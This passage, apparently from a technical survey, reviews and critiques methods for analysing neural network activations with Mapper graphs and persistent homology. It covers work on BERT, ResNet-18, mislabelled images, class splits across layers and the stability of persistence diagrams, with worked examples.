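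One path in the last layer of the fine-tuned BERT-base connects uses of "to" labelled as goals with uses labelled as organisations. According to the explanation, the contexts are varied at first, narrow to education and end with academic institutions. The consistency score was 0.86. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble distinguishing the two labels when the text is about education, and that more such training examples might help. This could be tested by adding the examples and measuring whether the errors decrease. In the last layer of ModernBERT, the word "government" forms two components. According to the explanation, one relates to public finances and the other to reform and politics.

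The tool can also connect two nodes through a series of generated sentences. GPT-4o turns a sentence from one node into a sentence from the other by changing about one word at a time, and the program places each intermediate sentence at the nearest node or edge. For the word "about", 13 intermediate sentences passed through three components: approximate amounts ("about 20 minutes"), topics ("about the car repair") and causes of a feeling. The sentences moved from topics to causes of a feeling when "some thoughts" became "doubts". This method is closer to an experiment than the other explanations because it changes the input and records where the new activation falls in the graph. But GPT-4o can choose many routes between the same two sentences, and Yan and colleagues regard this part of the tool as exploratory.

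### What a stable explanation leaves open

A high consistency score means that GPT-4o gave similar descriptions of two similar sets of sentences. Yan and colleagues state that this measures stability and does not establish that the explanation is correct. A high score is fairly easy to get because the second step discards variations whose vectors move away from the node, and these are the cases most likely to show that an explanation is wrong. If GPT-4o attributes a node to a financial context, for instance, the most useful sentences would be ones without that context, to see whether the word leaves the node.

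The same language model also writes both explanations from the same prompt, so they will share a style and any systematic mistakes. A vague explanation can score especially well, because "words used in an economic context" would still fit an economic text after almost any small change. Interpreting a score of 0.86 requires knowing the typical score for two unrelated nodes from the same data set. One of the experts who tried the tool asked for such a reference point.

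The prompt for paths introduces a further bias because it includes the claim that word usage "evolves across clusters of sentences over time" and an instruction to GPT-4o to describe the change. The nodes of a path have no order in time, and when the lens is the norm, their order largely reflects the lengths of the vectors. A language model given this prompt is likely to describe a development whether or not there is one. This could easily be checked by shuffling the nodes of a path and asking for another explanation.

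Yan and colleagues also ran a study with six experts: a master's student, three doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers. None had used Mapper before. In 90-minute sessions, the experts explored BERT-base's activations for the *World Factbook* text and interpreted parts of the graph with the tool's help. They found the explanations quick and useful, though sometimes generic or wordy.

The study produced 26 cases in which an expert judged an explanation. The experts confirmed 19, rejected 3, were undecided about 2, and gave no clear verdict on the other 2. Yan and colleagues' details of each case suggest that these confirmations are weak evidence. When experts had formed a concrete hypothesis before reading the explanation, they confirmed 4 of 7 and rejected 2. When they had only a general idea or none, they confirmed 15 of 19 and rejected 1. These numbers are too small for a firm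 conclusion, but they fit the worry that people with no view of their own find it harder to reject a fluent explanation.

One rejected explanation was stable but hardly distinguished the two components it described, both related to the word "resource". An expert thought that one component was about island countries and the other about countries on land. GPT-4o described one as being about "abundance or lack" and the other about "scarcity", with a consistency score of 0.92. The expert rejected the explanation, reread the sentences and found island countries in the second component as well, so his own hypothesis was also incomplete.

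A stronger test would use a node's explanation to predict which new sentences fall in the node. After one person writes down the explanation, a second person or a different language model should choose sentences that fit it and others that contain the same word but don't fit, without seeing the activations. If the explanation is right, far more of the fitting sentences should fall in the node.

### Finding wrong labels with class probabilities

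When a node's contents disagree with its labels, the labels may be wrong. *Topological structure of complex predictions* (Liu, Dey and Gleich, 2022) introduces a variant of Mapper for finding such cases. It uses the probability that a classifier assigns to each class as a lens, so a classifier with ten classes has ten lenses.

Ordinary Mapper copes badly with so many lenses. Ten intervals for each of ten lenses would make ten billion boxes, nearly all of them empty. Liu and colleagues therefore let the data decide where to cut:

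1. They link each input to its nearest neighbours, usually by comparing activation vectors.
2. They smooth the class probabilities by repeatedly mixing each input's values with the average of its neighbours' values.
3. Within each connected group of inputs, they find the class whose probability varies most and cut its range into two slightly overlapping halves.
4. They split each half into its connected pieces and repeat the third step until each piece is small enough or its probabilities hardly vary.
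5. Each final piece becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes that share an input.

They also merge very small nodes and add extra edges to join small components to their closest neighbours. These extra edges make the graph easier to explore, but unlike ordinary Mapper edges, they don't represent shared points.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes with 12,894 training images. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new last layer for the ten classes. Among the images that the classifier took for petrol pumps, they noticed seven labelled "cassette player" that were photographs of cars. They suspect that these came from adverts for cars with a cassette player. The labelling errors are visible in the photographs, so this finding doesn't depend on trusting the graph.

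To check whether the discovery was repeatable, they trained the last layer 100 times. They looked for graphs in which most of the seven images were close together in one component and had neighbours from another class. All seven images met these conditions for 74 of the models, and at least four did for the rest. The models misclassified only 1.3 of the seven on average, so a list of wrong predictions would have left out most of them. None of 10,000 random groups of seven images met the conditions.

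This check is less demanding than it appears from the numbers. Liu and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so the 100 models should share the same activations and therefore the same links between neighbouring images. The random groups are also an easy comparison, because seven photographs of cars look more alike than seven random photographs. Groups of seven similar images with correct labels would have been a fairer comparison.

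The same idea also gives an automatic error score. The method starts from the training inputs with known labels and spreads each label along the links for 10 or 20 steps. An input's estimated error is 1 − q, where q is the resulting share of its predicted label. The score is high when a prediction has little support from nearby training data. In an artificial example with 1,000 points, the score ranked a wrong prediction above a correct one 95 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the classifier's own uncertainty. In a set of chest X-rays, it ranked an incorrect annotation above a correct one 75 per cent of the time.

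Some problems come from the categories. In a graph of 39,747 Amazon products, the method highlighted confusion between "Routers" and "Networking Products". A router is a networking product, so no classifier could separate the two reliably. A second, more advanced classifier had the same difficulty, which supports this explanation.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with two others on Imagenette. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects a prediction, also found confusing "cassette player" images but took almost four hours, while their method took about one minute. An ordinary Mapper graph, with ten intervals per lens and DBSCAN, had a large component for each of the ten classes but didn't reveal the mislabelled cars. About 28 per cent of the images were missing from the graph or in tiny components. They report trying many versions of ordinary Mapper without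 success. These comparisons used class probabilities as lenses, and a Mapper graph with a single lens such as the norm might have done better or worse.

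## Following classes across layers and training

Branches and splits are easy to confuse. A branch is a division within one layer's Mapper graph between inputs at different lens values, such as a chain of nodes that divides into an arm of deer and an arm of horses. We find a split by comparing the same inputs at two depths or two stages of training. For example, a group of photographs may share a node in one layer's graph but land in separate nodes in a later layer's graph.

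### Branches and splits

A split between layers and a branch within a graph can each occur without the other. Suppose one layer's graph has a node {a, b, c, d} and the next layer's graph has two isolated nodes, {a, b} and {c, d}. The group has split, but neither graph has a branch. Now suppose a layer has a branching node B = {a, b, c, d} with arms C = {a, b, e} and D = {c, d, f}, and the next layer has the same three nodes. Both graphs have a branch, but no group has split.

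To track splits, a researcher builds both graphs from the same inputs and links a node in one graph to a node in the other whenever they share an input. The link's weight is the Jaccard index of the two nodes, the same measure that sets edge thickness within each graph.

The node {a, b, c, d} shares two inputs with {a, b}, and together they contain four distinct inputs, so the link between them has weight 2/4 = 0.5. The link to {c, d} also has weight 0.5. Reversing the order of the layers turns the split into a merge, in which {a, b} and {c, d} join to form {a, b, c, d}. The weights stay the same, so only the order of the layers distinguishes a split from a merge.

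A weight of 0.5 can also occur when a group exchanges one member for another, as with the nodes {a, b, c} and {b, c, d}, which share two of four distinct inputs. To distinguish this from a split or a merge, it helps to compute the share of the earlier node's inputs that reach the later node and the share of the later node's inputs that came from the earlier one. These shares are 1/2 and 1 for each link in the split, 1 and 1/2 for each link in the merge, and 2/3 and 2/3 in the exchange.

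Overlapping nodes create extra links. In the example where nothing changed, B has a link of weight 1 to its copy in the next layer, but also links of weight 0.4 to the copies of C and D. Those two extra links look like a split, so it is safer to check whether the later nodes are connected to each other. If the group occupies several components, it has separated at the chosen settings. Its vectors may just have a wider range of norms than before if the nodes it occupies are neighbours in a chain.

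Image networks pose a further problem, because a point often represents one random position in a photograph. If researchers sample new positions at each layer, a photograph could contribute a deer's head at one layer and a patch of grass at the next. The photograph would then move to another node because of the sampling.

### How the clustering radius can create a change

DBSCAN's radius ε determines which points share a node, but the scale of the activations varies between layers. Suppose four inputs a, b, c and d lie on a line at 0, 1, 2.5 and 3.5. With ε = 2, they form one cluster. If the next layer only doubles every activation, they move to 0, 2, 5 and 7. With ε still at 2, the gap of 3 separates {a, b} from {c, d}. The links record a split, although only the scale has changed. A layer that halved every activation could produce a false merge in the same way.

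Choosing ε again for each layer would fix this example, since doubling ε along with the activations keeps the cluster whole. However, the elbow rule sets ε from the whole cloud, so other inputs can affect the result. Suppose the four points are at 0, 1, 2.5 and 3.5 in both layers, but other classes spread out and the elbow rises from 1.2 to 2. The graphs then show {a, b} and {c, d} as separate clusters at the earlier layer and as one cluster at the later layer, even though none of the four points has moved.

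Dividing the gap between two groups by the spacing inside them avoids both errors. In all these examples the ratio is 1.5. For real activations, a researcher could find the smallest ε at which two classes join, divide it by a typical distance between neighbours within those classes, and plot the result for each layer. It also helps to build two graphs of the same layer's activations with slightly different settings. Any splits between those two graphs come from the settings, so their number is a baseline for the splits between layers.

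### When classes separate in ResNet-18

Purvine and colleagues studied how CIFAR-10 classes separate with depth in ResNet-18. They built Mapper graphs at six convolutional layers, numbered from 0 to 16, and compared them mostly by eye, without linking nodes between graphs. At layer 16, the last, the graphs have the mixed, low-norm centre and single-class, high-norm branches described earlier. The separation weakens steadily towards the earlier layers. Node-wise and class-wise purity are both higher in deeper layers, which supports the visual impression.

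They chose a new ε for each layer and sampling method with the elbow rule:

| Positions used | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 4.50 | 6.80 | 7.69 | 5.04 | 4.22 | 8.71 |
| All | 3.50 | 4.50 | 5.41 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 8.52 |
| Top foreground position | 4.99 | 8.51 | 11.87 | 9.29 | 8.50 | 10.65 |
| Top background position | 4.85 | 8.20 | 12.41 | 9.20 | 8.19 | 12.09 |

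Between layers 15 and 16, ε doubles for random positions and more than triples for all positions. A larger radius tends to join clusters, so the classes must have moved apart enough to outweigh this increase and produce the branches at layer 16. But the graphs don't show how much of that movement came from a change in the arrangement of the activations and how much from a change in their overall scale. The rise in purity is similarly hard to interpret, because node-wise purity penalises large nodes and ε affects node size.

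Purvine and colleagues report notable class branches already at layer 15 with foreground sampling, and less obvious ones with random positions or all positions. Background sampling also separates the classes clearly at layer 15, so they conclude that background pixels probably play an important role. Ballester and colleagues are doubtful in their survey, writing that class branches "seemed to appear at earlier layers, although this is not evident from the experiments". Their doubt is reasonable, since the claim depends on a visual comparison of a few graphs and the purity scores differ little between sampling methods.

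If the earlier separation is real, it may have little to do with foreground and background. Both sampling methods count pixels in a position's receptive field. Positions near the centre of the grid tend to have more of their receptive field inside the image, so they can have high counts under both methods. The values of ε fit this explanation. At layer 15 they are nearly the same for foreground and background positions, 8.50 and 8.19, and about twice the value for random positions. Sampling only the central positions, without segmentation, would be a simple test.

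Rathore and colleagues compare horses and deer across the layers of a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 images with 93 per cent accuracy. In the last layer, a node containing both classes branches into one arm of deer and another of horses. No earlier layer shows such a clear fork. They conclude that TopoAct reveals the layer at which the network begins to differentiate the two classes.

This conclusion is too strong. Horses and deer could already point in different directions at an earlier layer without forming a fork, if ε was too large or if their norms covered the wrong range. A better test would train a simple linear classifier to tell horses from deer at each layer. High accuracy at an earlier layer would show that the network had begun to distinguish them before the fork appeared. This matters in practice because Rathore and colleagues suggest using forks to decide on repairs. They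 propose widening the later layers or adding training data when a network still confuses two classes after the fork, but they don't test either repair.

TopoAct can display three neighbouring layers side by side and highlight every node in which a chosen class is among the three most common. The highlighting follows class labels rather than individual inputs, so it can't show whether the photographs in one node stay together in the next layer. Rathore and colleagues describe tracking a branching node across layers as a difficult problem for future work.

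Purvine and colleagues found similar branches in four ImageNet networks, ranging from 6.6 million to 61.1 million parameters, with both random and foreground positions. However, their graphs of these networks cover only the last layer, so they don't show whether separation grows with depth or appears earlier with foreground sampling.

### Linking two graphs

*TopoAlign*, by Yan and colleagues, links nodes as described above. It combines two Mapper graphs into a joint graph, which keeps the edges of both and adds a link wherever a node in one shares an input with a node in the other. It then applies spectral clustering, a method that divides a graph into groups with many connections inside them and few between them. A group typically contains a region from each graph, and the tool classifies the pair by how its components match:

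- **One-to-one:** one component corresponds mainly to one component in the other graph.
- **Fan-out:** one component corresponds to several, which is a split if the other graph comes later.
- **Fan-in:** several components correspond to one, which is a merge.
- **Crossing:** several components on each side partly overlap.
- **Vanishing or appearance:** a component has no counterpart.

Yan and colleagues tested the tool on a BERT model that they fine-tuned for six epochs on the prepositions and possessives of STREUSLE. The data has 4,872 labelled words and 57 possible labels. They took the norm lens, the 50 intervals and the 50 per cent overlap from TopoBERT, an earlier system for studying fine-tuning with Mapper. With that much overlap, most words fall in two intervals, so a single word can create up to four links between the graphs. The Jaccard weights help keep links based on one or two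 words from dominating the layout.

In the last layer, more components contained a mixture of labels after two epochs of training than after six. For example, one component at epoch 2 mixed two uses of "like", as in "it seems like it's healthier too" and "I felt like I was in heaven", and the model labelled 64.5 per cent of its words correctly. By epoch 6 the two uses had separated completely and accuracy was 100 per cent. In a crossing, words about a time, a starting time and a circumstance were partly mixed at epoch 2 and later formed separate components.

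Some components also merged during training. At epoch 2, "since", "as" and "after" formed one component and "for" another, but by epoch 6 the two had joined. Yan and colleagues interpret this as the model grouping different words that share a meaning label. Other groups hardly changed, such as a component of words like "my" in "my hair", labelled as referring to a whole. It already had 100 per cent accuracy at epoch 2, so the model seems to have learned this use early.

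Since this fine-tuning rewards separation by label, these cases are useful mainly for showing which words the model separated late and for linking that separation to fewer errors. A split without a change in accuracy is harder to interpret. One component of words labelled as identity became three by epoch 6, one with "as" and two with "of", all with 100 per cent accuracy. Yan and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overfitting, but it could also come from the clustering radius, ε. They state that both graphs use identical settings, yet they choose ε with the elbow rule, which can give a different value for each graph. If the model were overfitting, it should also perform worse on new sentences, which the graphs alone can't show.

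The number of splits also depends on how the tool weights the edges. By default, it weights edges within each graph and links between the graphs equally. With that setting, the comparison of epochs 2 and 6 produced 78 pairs of regions and cut one component at epoch 2 into seven regions. When Yan and colleagues gave more weight to the edges within the epoch-2 graph, those seven regions merged into one. They present the regions as starting points for exploration, and a count of splits from a single setting would be weak evidence about the model.

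In layer 3 of the fine-tuned model, each component contains uses of a single word, largely regardless of meaning. By layer 7, the model has separated different uses of the same word, so most components have a single label, but many labels are still spread over several components. By layer 12, the last, these components have merged, so that different words with the same label are together.

*TopoAlign* compares only two graphs at a time, so Yan and colleagues built this sequence by comparing layers 3 and 7 separately with layer 12. They warn that the automatic matching can be poor when the two sets of activations are very different, which is more likely for layers far apart.

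The same method can compare graphs with no natural order. Yan and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space, using 5,000 image–caption pairs. The image graph grouped images of women with images of women beside fire hydrants, and kept images of hydrants alone separate. The caption graph grouped captions about hydrants with captions about women beside hydrants. The links cross because the two graphs divide the same pairs differently. This is not a split or a merge, because neither graph comes first.

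### Measuring the distance between graphs

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know how much two graphs differ overall. McCabe (2018), in *Mapper Comparison with Wasserstein Metrics*, proposes a distance based on optimal transport, which measures the least total cost of turning one distribution of weight into another. Each node receives weight in proportion to the number of points in it. The cost of moving weight from node x in one graph to node y in the other is

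½ (|s(x) − s(y)| + d(x, y)),

where d(x, y) is the distance between the two nodes in the original space and s(x) measures how far x is from the other nodes in its component. The distance therefore reflects both the shape of the graphs and the location of their nodes.

McCabe designed this method for comparing Mapper graphs to detect when new data no longer fit an old graph, and did not apply it to activations. The graphs don't need to share any inputs, so the method is useful for comparing a network's responses to two different sets of photographs. But the distance d(x, y) only makes sense if both graphs are built from points in the same space. The method could therefore compare one layer before and after a change to the images, but not two layers with 256 and 512 units.

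Such a distance also ignores which inputs are in each node. Suppose one graph has nodes {a, b} and {c, d}, and another has {a, c} and {b, d} at the same two locations. The distance between the graphs is zero, even though the groups have exchanged members. Linking nodes that share inputs reveals the change, because it gives four links of weight 1/3 instead of the two links of weight 1 it would give if the groups had stayed the same. Links are therefore more informative than a single distance for following classes through a network, where the same inputs are available at every layer.

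### Linking every layer of a small network

*Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* presents a method that links all the layers at once, for networks made only of fully connected layers. The method starts at the output and works backwards. It covers the output values with overlapping sets, finds the activations in the previous layer that lead into each set, and divides these into connected pieces. The pieces become the sets for that layer, and the method repeats the procedure until it reaches the input. Each set then leads into exactly one set in the next layer. An input's trajectory is the sequence of sets it passes through, and the trajectory graph shows the trajectories together.

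This makes the links unambiguous, but it also means that trajectories in the graph can only merge, never split, whatever the network does. If two inputs are in the same set at one layer, they stay together at every later layer. The split of {a, b, c, d} into {a, b} and {c, d} could never appear, because the method would already have used the later division to separate the inputs at the earlier layer.

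Finding every activation that leads into a given output set is usually impractical, so the experiments use a simpler version. Two inputs are joined at a layer only if they lie within that layer's radius of each other, are also joined at the next layer, and fall in the same set at the output. Connections can therefore appear but never disappear from one layer to the next, so groups can again only merge. The paper proves that small changes to the output cover cause only small changes in the persistence diagrams, but this theorem applies to the original construction and does not extend to the choice of a separate radius for each layer.

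In one experiment, a network with three hidden units learned to separate two concentric circles of points. The radii used to group the points were 0.5 at the input, 0.4 at the hidden layer and 0.2 at the output. Two main groups, of 150 and 147 points, remained separate throughout, while two tiny groups, containing three points in total, joined one of the main groups at the output. The separation at the output was sensitive to the radius, as the two classes would have joined at 0.21.

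The links can also track loops across layers. The input and the hidden layer each have two prominent loops, but only one of the input's loops continues into the hidden layer. The other disappears and a new one forms. Comparing the number of loops would miss this change. The tracking result again depends on the chosen radii.

A second experiment used heart-rate recordings from 2,126 fetuses, grouped into normal and concerning patterns. In a network with four hidden layers, all the changes in pieces and loops occurred within the first three layers. Paluzo-Hidalgo, the author, inferred that the network was larger than necessary and trained one with a single hidden layer, which reached 96 per cent accuracy. The paper doesn't give the larger network's accuracy for comparison. The lack of later changes is also weaker evidence than it seems that the network was too large, because once the number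 of pieces has fallen to the number at the output, it can't change again, even if later layers move the classes much further apart.

### Noise and adversarial training

Researchers can also study how classes separate by changing the inputs slightly. Purvine and colleagues added random noise to every pixel of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and rebuilt the graphs at layer 16. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the graphs looked much the same. At higher levels, the branches became less distinct and the classes mixed. At 0.3, the branches were still clear in the graph built from the top five foreground positions in each image, but less clear in those built from only the top position or from all positions. They suggest that using five positions may make the graph more robust.

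Noise could also mix the classes just by weakening the network's overall response, because ε stayed fixed for these graphs and DBSCAN can merge short vectors whatever their directions. Comparing the activation norms with and without noise would show whether the response weakened. If it did, a second set of graphs with ε reduced in proportion would show how much of the mixing remained.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly, and adversarial training includes them in the training data. *Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training*, a 2023 workshop paper, uses Mapper to study the effects of this training. According to Ballester and colleagues, the experiments covered a simple fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with graphs from one of the deepest layers.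 The paper reports that stronger attacks make samples harder to tell apart by their activations, and that this lowers accuracy.

The link with accuracy is expected, because a network computes its answer from its deepest activations. If two classes are thoroughly mixed there, the remaining layers are unlikely to separate them. Graphs of one deep layer can't show where in the network an attack takes effect. A researcher could find out by running each image and its attacked version through the same network and linking their nodes at every layer. The first layer where an attacked deer image no longer falls in the same nodes as other deer images would be a good place to look for the cause.

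## Computing persistent homology of activations

Persistent homology doesn't need Mapper's lens or cover, and it works through every radius instead of fixing one.

### Counting holes

The Betti numbers β₀, β₁ and β₂ are the counts of pieces, loops and hollows introduced earlier.

Otter, Porter and colleagues (2015), in *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology*, explain how to get these counts from linear algebra. A set of edges is a cycle if it has no loose ends, and a boundary if it is the outline of a set of filled triangles. A cycle that isn't a boundary goes around a hole. Let ∂ₚ be the matrix that sends each p-dimensional simplex to its faces of one dimension lower, with arithmetic modulo 2. Then

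βₚ = dim ker ∂ₚ − rank ∂ₚ₊₁,

which is the number of independent cycles minus the number of independent boundaries. For example, take eight points joined in a ring by eight edges. The matrix ∂₁ has rank 7, so β₀ = 8 − 7 = 1. There are no triangles, so β₁ = (8 − 7) − 0 = 1. The ring is one piece with one loop.

### Growing the scale

To compute the persistent homology of a cloud of activation vectors, a researcher, or more often a program, takes these steps:

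1. Compute the distance between every pair of points and store the results in a matrix.
2. For a scale t, build the Vietoris–Rips complex, which contains every group of points whose pairwise distances are all at most t.
3. Increase t from zero. Each edge, triangle or larger simplex enters when t reaches the longest distance between its points, and nothing ever leaves.
4. Record the scale at which each piece, loop or hollow appears (its birth) and the scale at which it merges or fills in (its death).
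5. Plot each (birth, death) pair as a point, which gives the persistence diagram.

Each simplex added to the complex either creates a hole of its own dimension or removes a hole one dimension lower. An edge either closes a loop or joins two pieces, and a triangle either completes a closed surface or fills a loop. The program pairs each simplex that creates a hole with the one that removes it.

The persistence of a feature is its death minus its birth, so long-lived features lie far above the diagonal of the persistence diagram. Researchers often treat long bars as real and short ones as noise, but Otter and colleagues warn that this is not always correct, because short and medium bars carry the useful information in some applications.

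Definitions of the scale also differ. Otter and colleagues' formal definition joins points up to 2ε apart at scale ε, which halves every birth and death value compared with the definition above.

### A ring and a Y

Eight equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have only four different distances between them:

| Scale | Points that become joined | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8 | 0 |
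| 0.765 | one step apart | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 | two steps apart | 1 | 1 |
| 1.848 | three steps apart | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | opposite | 1 | 0 |

The loop has the birth-death pair (0.765, 1.848). It survives at 1.414 because the triangles formed by the new edges cover only the rim. At 1.848, triangles with sides spanning three, three and two steps cover the centre and fill the hole.

Vietoris–Rips complexes can also have holes that the underlying shape lacks. At scales between 1.848 and 2, every pair of points is joined except the four opposite pairs. The complex is then a four-dimensional analogue of the hollow octahedron, so the diagram includes a hole in dimension 3 even though the points lie on a flat circle.

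The ten points used earlier for Mapper, (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3), (±1,4), (±2,5) and (±3,6), form a letter Y. At scale 0 each point is a separate piece, which gives ten bars. At scale 1 the four points of the stem join, which ends three bars. At scale 1.414 the points of both arms join the stem, which ends six more. The remaining bar never ends. No loop appears at any scale, because every longer edge arrives together with a triangle that fills the loop it would close. Ten points on a straight line with the same gaps would give the same nine finite bars and no loop, so persistent homology does not detect the branch in this example.

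The branch appears if the points enter in order of height instead. Joining all points up to 1.5 apart gives the nine edges of the Y, and this graph stays fixed. A sweep down from height 6 then adds each point and its edges as it reaches that point. The two tips enter at height 6 as separate pieces, grow down the arms, and merge when the point (0,3) enters. One piece therefore dies at height 3, so the branch is recorded as a bar from 6 to 3.

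This bar depends on the function and the direction of the sweep. Sweeping upwards produces no finite bar, because the stem enters first and the arms grow out of it. Sweeping by horizontal position misses the branch too. The bar is less sensitive to the joining distance. At distance 2 it shortens, running from 6 to 4, whereas the Mapper graph with the same lens lost the fork.

### Dimension 0 is single-linkage clustering

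Single-linkage clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest gap between them. Two pieces of a Vietoris–Rips complex merge when the scale reaches this gap, so the lengths of the finite bars in dimension 0 are the merge heights of single-linkage clustering. They are also the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the points. Ripser, a widely used program for persistent homology, computes dimension-0 bars with a standard algorithm for such trees, as Bauer explains in *Ripser* (2019).

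Gower and Ross described the link between single linkage and minimum spanning trees in 1969, decades before anyone applied persistent homology to neural networks. Dimension-0 bars alone are therefore a clustering result, and claims of a new topological discovery based only on them should be judged as such. The same is true of summaries of these bars, such as the entropy of their lengths, which Malhotra and colleagues compute. In dimension 0, this entropy measures how evenly the total length of the spanning tree is divided among its edges.

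Dimension-0 bars contain less information than the tree diagram of a single-linkage clustering because they don't record which points merged. A single stray activation vector and a class of 500 inputs each produce a bar of the same length if the gap to the other points is the same. Anyone interpreting a long bar should therefore check how many points are on each side of the merge.

### Distances between diagrams

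Comparing two layers or two training stages requires a distance between their persistence diagrams. The main distances match the points of one diagram with those of the other. A point may also be matched with the diagonal, which amounts to deleting it. The distance between matched points (b, d) and (b′, d′) is the larger of |b − b′| and |d − d′|, and the distance from a point to the diagonal is half its persistence.

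The bottleneck distance is the largest distance between matched points in the best possible matching. For example, twelve points on the unit circle have a loop with birth 0.518 and death 1.732. The bottleneck distance between their loop diagram and that of the eight points is 0.25, the difference in births. The distance between the eight-point diagram and an empty one is 0.54, half the loop's persistence.

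The Wasserstein distance instead raises the distance between each matched pair to a power q, sums the results and takes the q-th root. This makes it sensitive to large numbers of small features. If one diagram has 100 extra loops of persistence 0.1, the bottleneck distance is 0.05, but the Wasserstein distance with q = 1 is 5. Malhotra and colleagues used a Wasserstein distance between loop diagrams to measure how fast a model's activations reorganise during training.

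The sliced Wasserstein distance is a faster alternative. The method adds points on the diagonal so that both diagrams have the same number of points, then projects them onto a line through the origin, where the best matching pairs the points in order. It repeats this for lines at many angles and combines the results. Purvine and colleagues used this distance to compare the layers of ResNet-18.

All three distances depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling every vector moves the eight-point loop to (1.531, 3.696). The optimal matching then deletes both loops, giving a bottleneck distance of 1.08, as if the two clouds had unrelated shapes. Activations therefore need some form of scaling before layers are compared.

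### What the stability theorem covers

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer proved that small changes to the function that orders the simplices cause only small changes in the persistence diagram. If every activation vector moves by at most δ, each pairwise distance changes by at most 2δ. Each simplex then enters at most 2δ earlier or later, so the bottleneck distance between the old and new diagrams is at most 2δ. A loop with persistence above 4δ can't disappear. This is a stronger guarantee than Mapper has, since a tiny change in a lens value can add or remove an edge of its graph.

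The theorem limits the effect of moving points but gives little protection against adding them. If a ninth point is added at the centre of the eight-point circle, it is at distance 1 from all the others. At scale 1 it forms a triangle with each pair of neighbouring points on the circle. These triangles fill the loop, reducing its persistence from 1.08 to 0.23. One unusual input can therefore greatly reduce the persistence of a loop formed by the activations of all the other inputs.

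The theorem also doesn't guarantee that two distance measures will give similar results. On the unit circle, cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance, so the simplices enter in the same order but at different scales. The eight-point loop changes from (0.765, 1.848) to (0.293, 1.707) and looks considerably more prominent. If the vectors also differ in length, the order of the simplices can change, and loops can appear or vanish.

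### Cost, subsampling and landmarks

The number of simplices grows quickly with the number of points. A cloud of n points has up to n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triangles, and finding loops can require all of them. A cloud of 1,000 points has up to about 500,000 edges and 166 million triangles. Each of TopoAct's clouds has 300,000 activation vectors, which could form 4.5 quadrillion triangles. Finding hollows also requires tetrahedra, and 1,000 points can form up to 41 billion.

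Ripser saves memory by recomputing parts of the calculation when needed instead of storing everything. It also identifies many pairs with equal birth and death scales without the full matrix calculation. By default, it stops at the smallest scale at which some point is joined to all the others, since no holes can remain after that. In Bauer's tests on a desktop computer, Ripser found the loops among 2,000 points in 2.4 seconds. It took 0.66 seconds to find both loops and hollows among 192 points on a sphere, compared with almost ten minutes for an older program.

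Lowering the maximum scale makes it possible to process larger point clouds. With a small maximum scale, Ripser processed 50,000 points from a doughnut-shaped surface in about two minutes, using 8 gigabytes of memory. But a loop still open at the maximum scale has no recorded death, so its persistence is unknown.

Most studies of activations use random subsamples. Purvine and colleagues averaged their distances over ten batches of 1,000 images. Malhotra and colleagues averaged the summaries of 64 subsamples for each point cloud. Because these subsamples overlapped, they were not independent, and counting the 64 results as separate evidence would have exaggerated the certainty of the findings. Malhotra and colleagues therefore based their statistical tests on the averages.

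Every subsample in a comparison should have the same number of points, because the number of points affects when loops are born, as the twelve-point and eight-point circles show.

Landmarks are points chosen to cover the cloud evenly. A common method starts with any point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. If every point is within r of a landmark, the bottleneck distance between the full diagram and the landmark diagram is at most 2r. Random subsampling has no such guarantee for a particular sample. However, the farthest-point rule picks outliers early, so it is a poor choice for language model activations that still include tokens with extreme vectors.

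### Why noise in many dimensions hides loops

The stability theorem is much less useful in spaces with many dimensions, because small errors in many coordinates add up to a large displacement. If each of d coordinates receives independent random noise with standard deviation σ, a point moves by about σ√d. With σ = 0.25, a point moves by about 0.35 in two dimensions but 1.77 in fifty, which is more than the radius of a unit circle. The theorem still holds, but its bound is then too large to guarantee that the circle's loop will still be detected.

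Noise also makes all distances more alike. The average squared distance between noisy versions of two points x and y is

‖x − y‖² + 2dσ².

For the unit circle in fifty dimensions with σ = 0.25, the second term is 6.25. Two points that started in the same place end up about 2.5 apart, and two that started on opposite sides end up about 3.2 apart. These distances vary randomly by around 0.25 from pair to pair, so most of the contrast between near and far points that defined the circle is gone.

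Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, tested persistent homology on 1,000 noisy points from a circle. In two dimensions, noise mainly made the loop die earlier, because stray points fell into the middle. In twenty dimensions, it delayed the loop's birth. In fifty, the loop's birth and death scales both rose, and the true loop could not be told apart from false ones. They scored each diagram by the gap between the longest and second-longest bars, divided by the length of the longest. With Euclidean distance in fifty dimensions, the score fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2. t-SNE and UMAP still showed a ring at 0.25, so their plots can show a loop that standard persistent homology misses.

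These scatter methods succeed because a point's nearest neighbours still carry information after the distances have become similar. Damrich and colleagues therefore join each point to its k nearest neighbours and measure distances in the resulting graph. The simplest measure is the length of the shortest path, but a single false edge across the circle can shorten paths enough to destroy the loop.

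Spectral distances avoid this by taking all paths into account. One of them, effective resistance, uses a random walk that moves along a randomly chosen edge at each step. Let Hᵢⱼ be the average number of steps from point i to point j, dᵢ the number of edges at i, and vol the sum of all the dᵢ. The version that Damrich and colleagues recommend is

rᵢⱼ = (Hᵢⱼ + Hⱼᵢ) / vol − 1/dᵢ − 1/dⱼ + 2aᵢⱼ / (dᵢdⱼ),

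where aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins i and j and 0 otherwise. The terms after the first are a correction. Without them, in a large graph the result depends almost entirely on how many edges i and j have. Diffusion distance, another spectral method, starts one walk at i and another at j, and compares where they are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. A few false edges have little effect on either measure because a walker seldom takes them.

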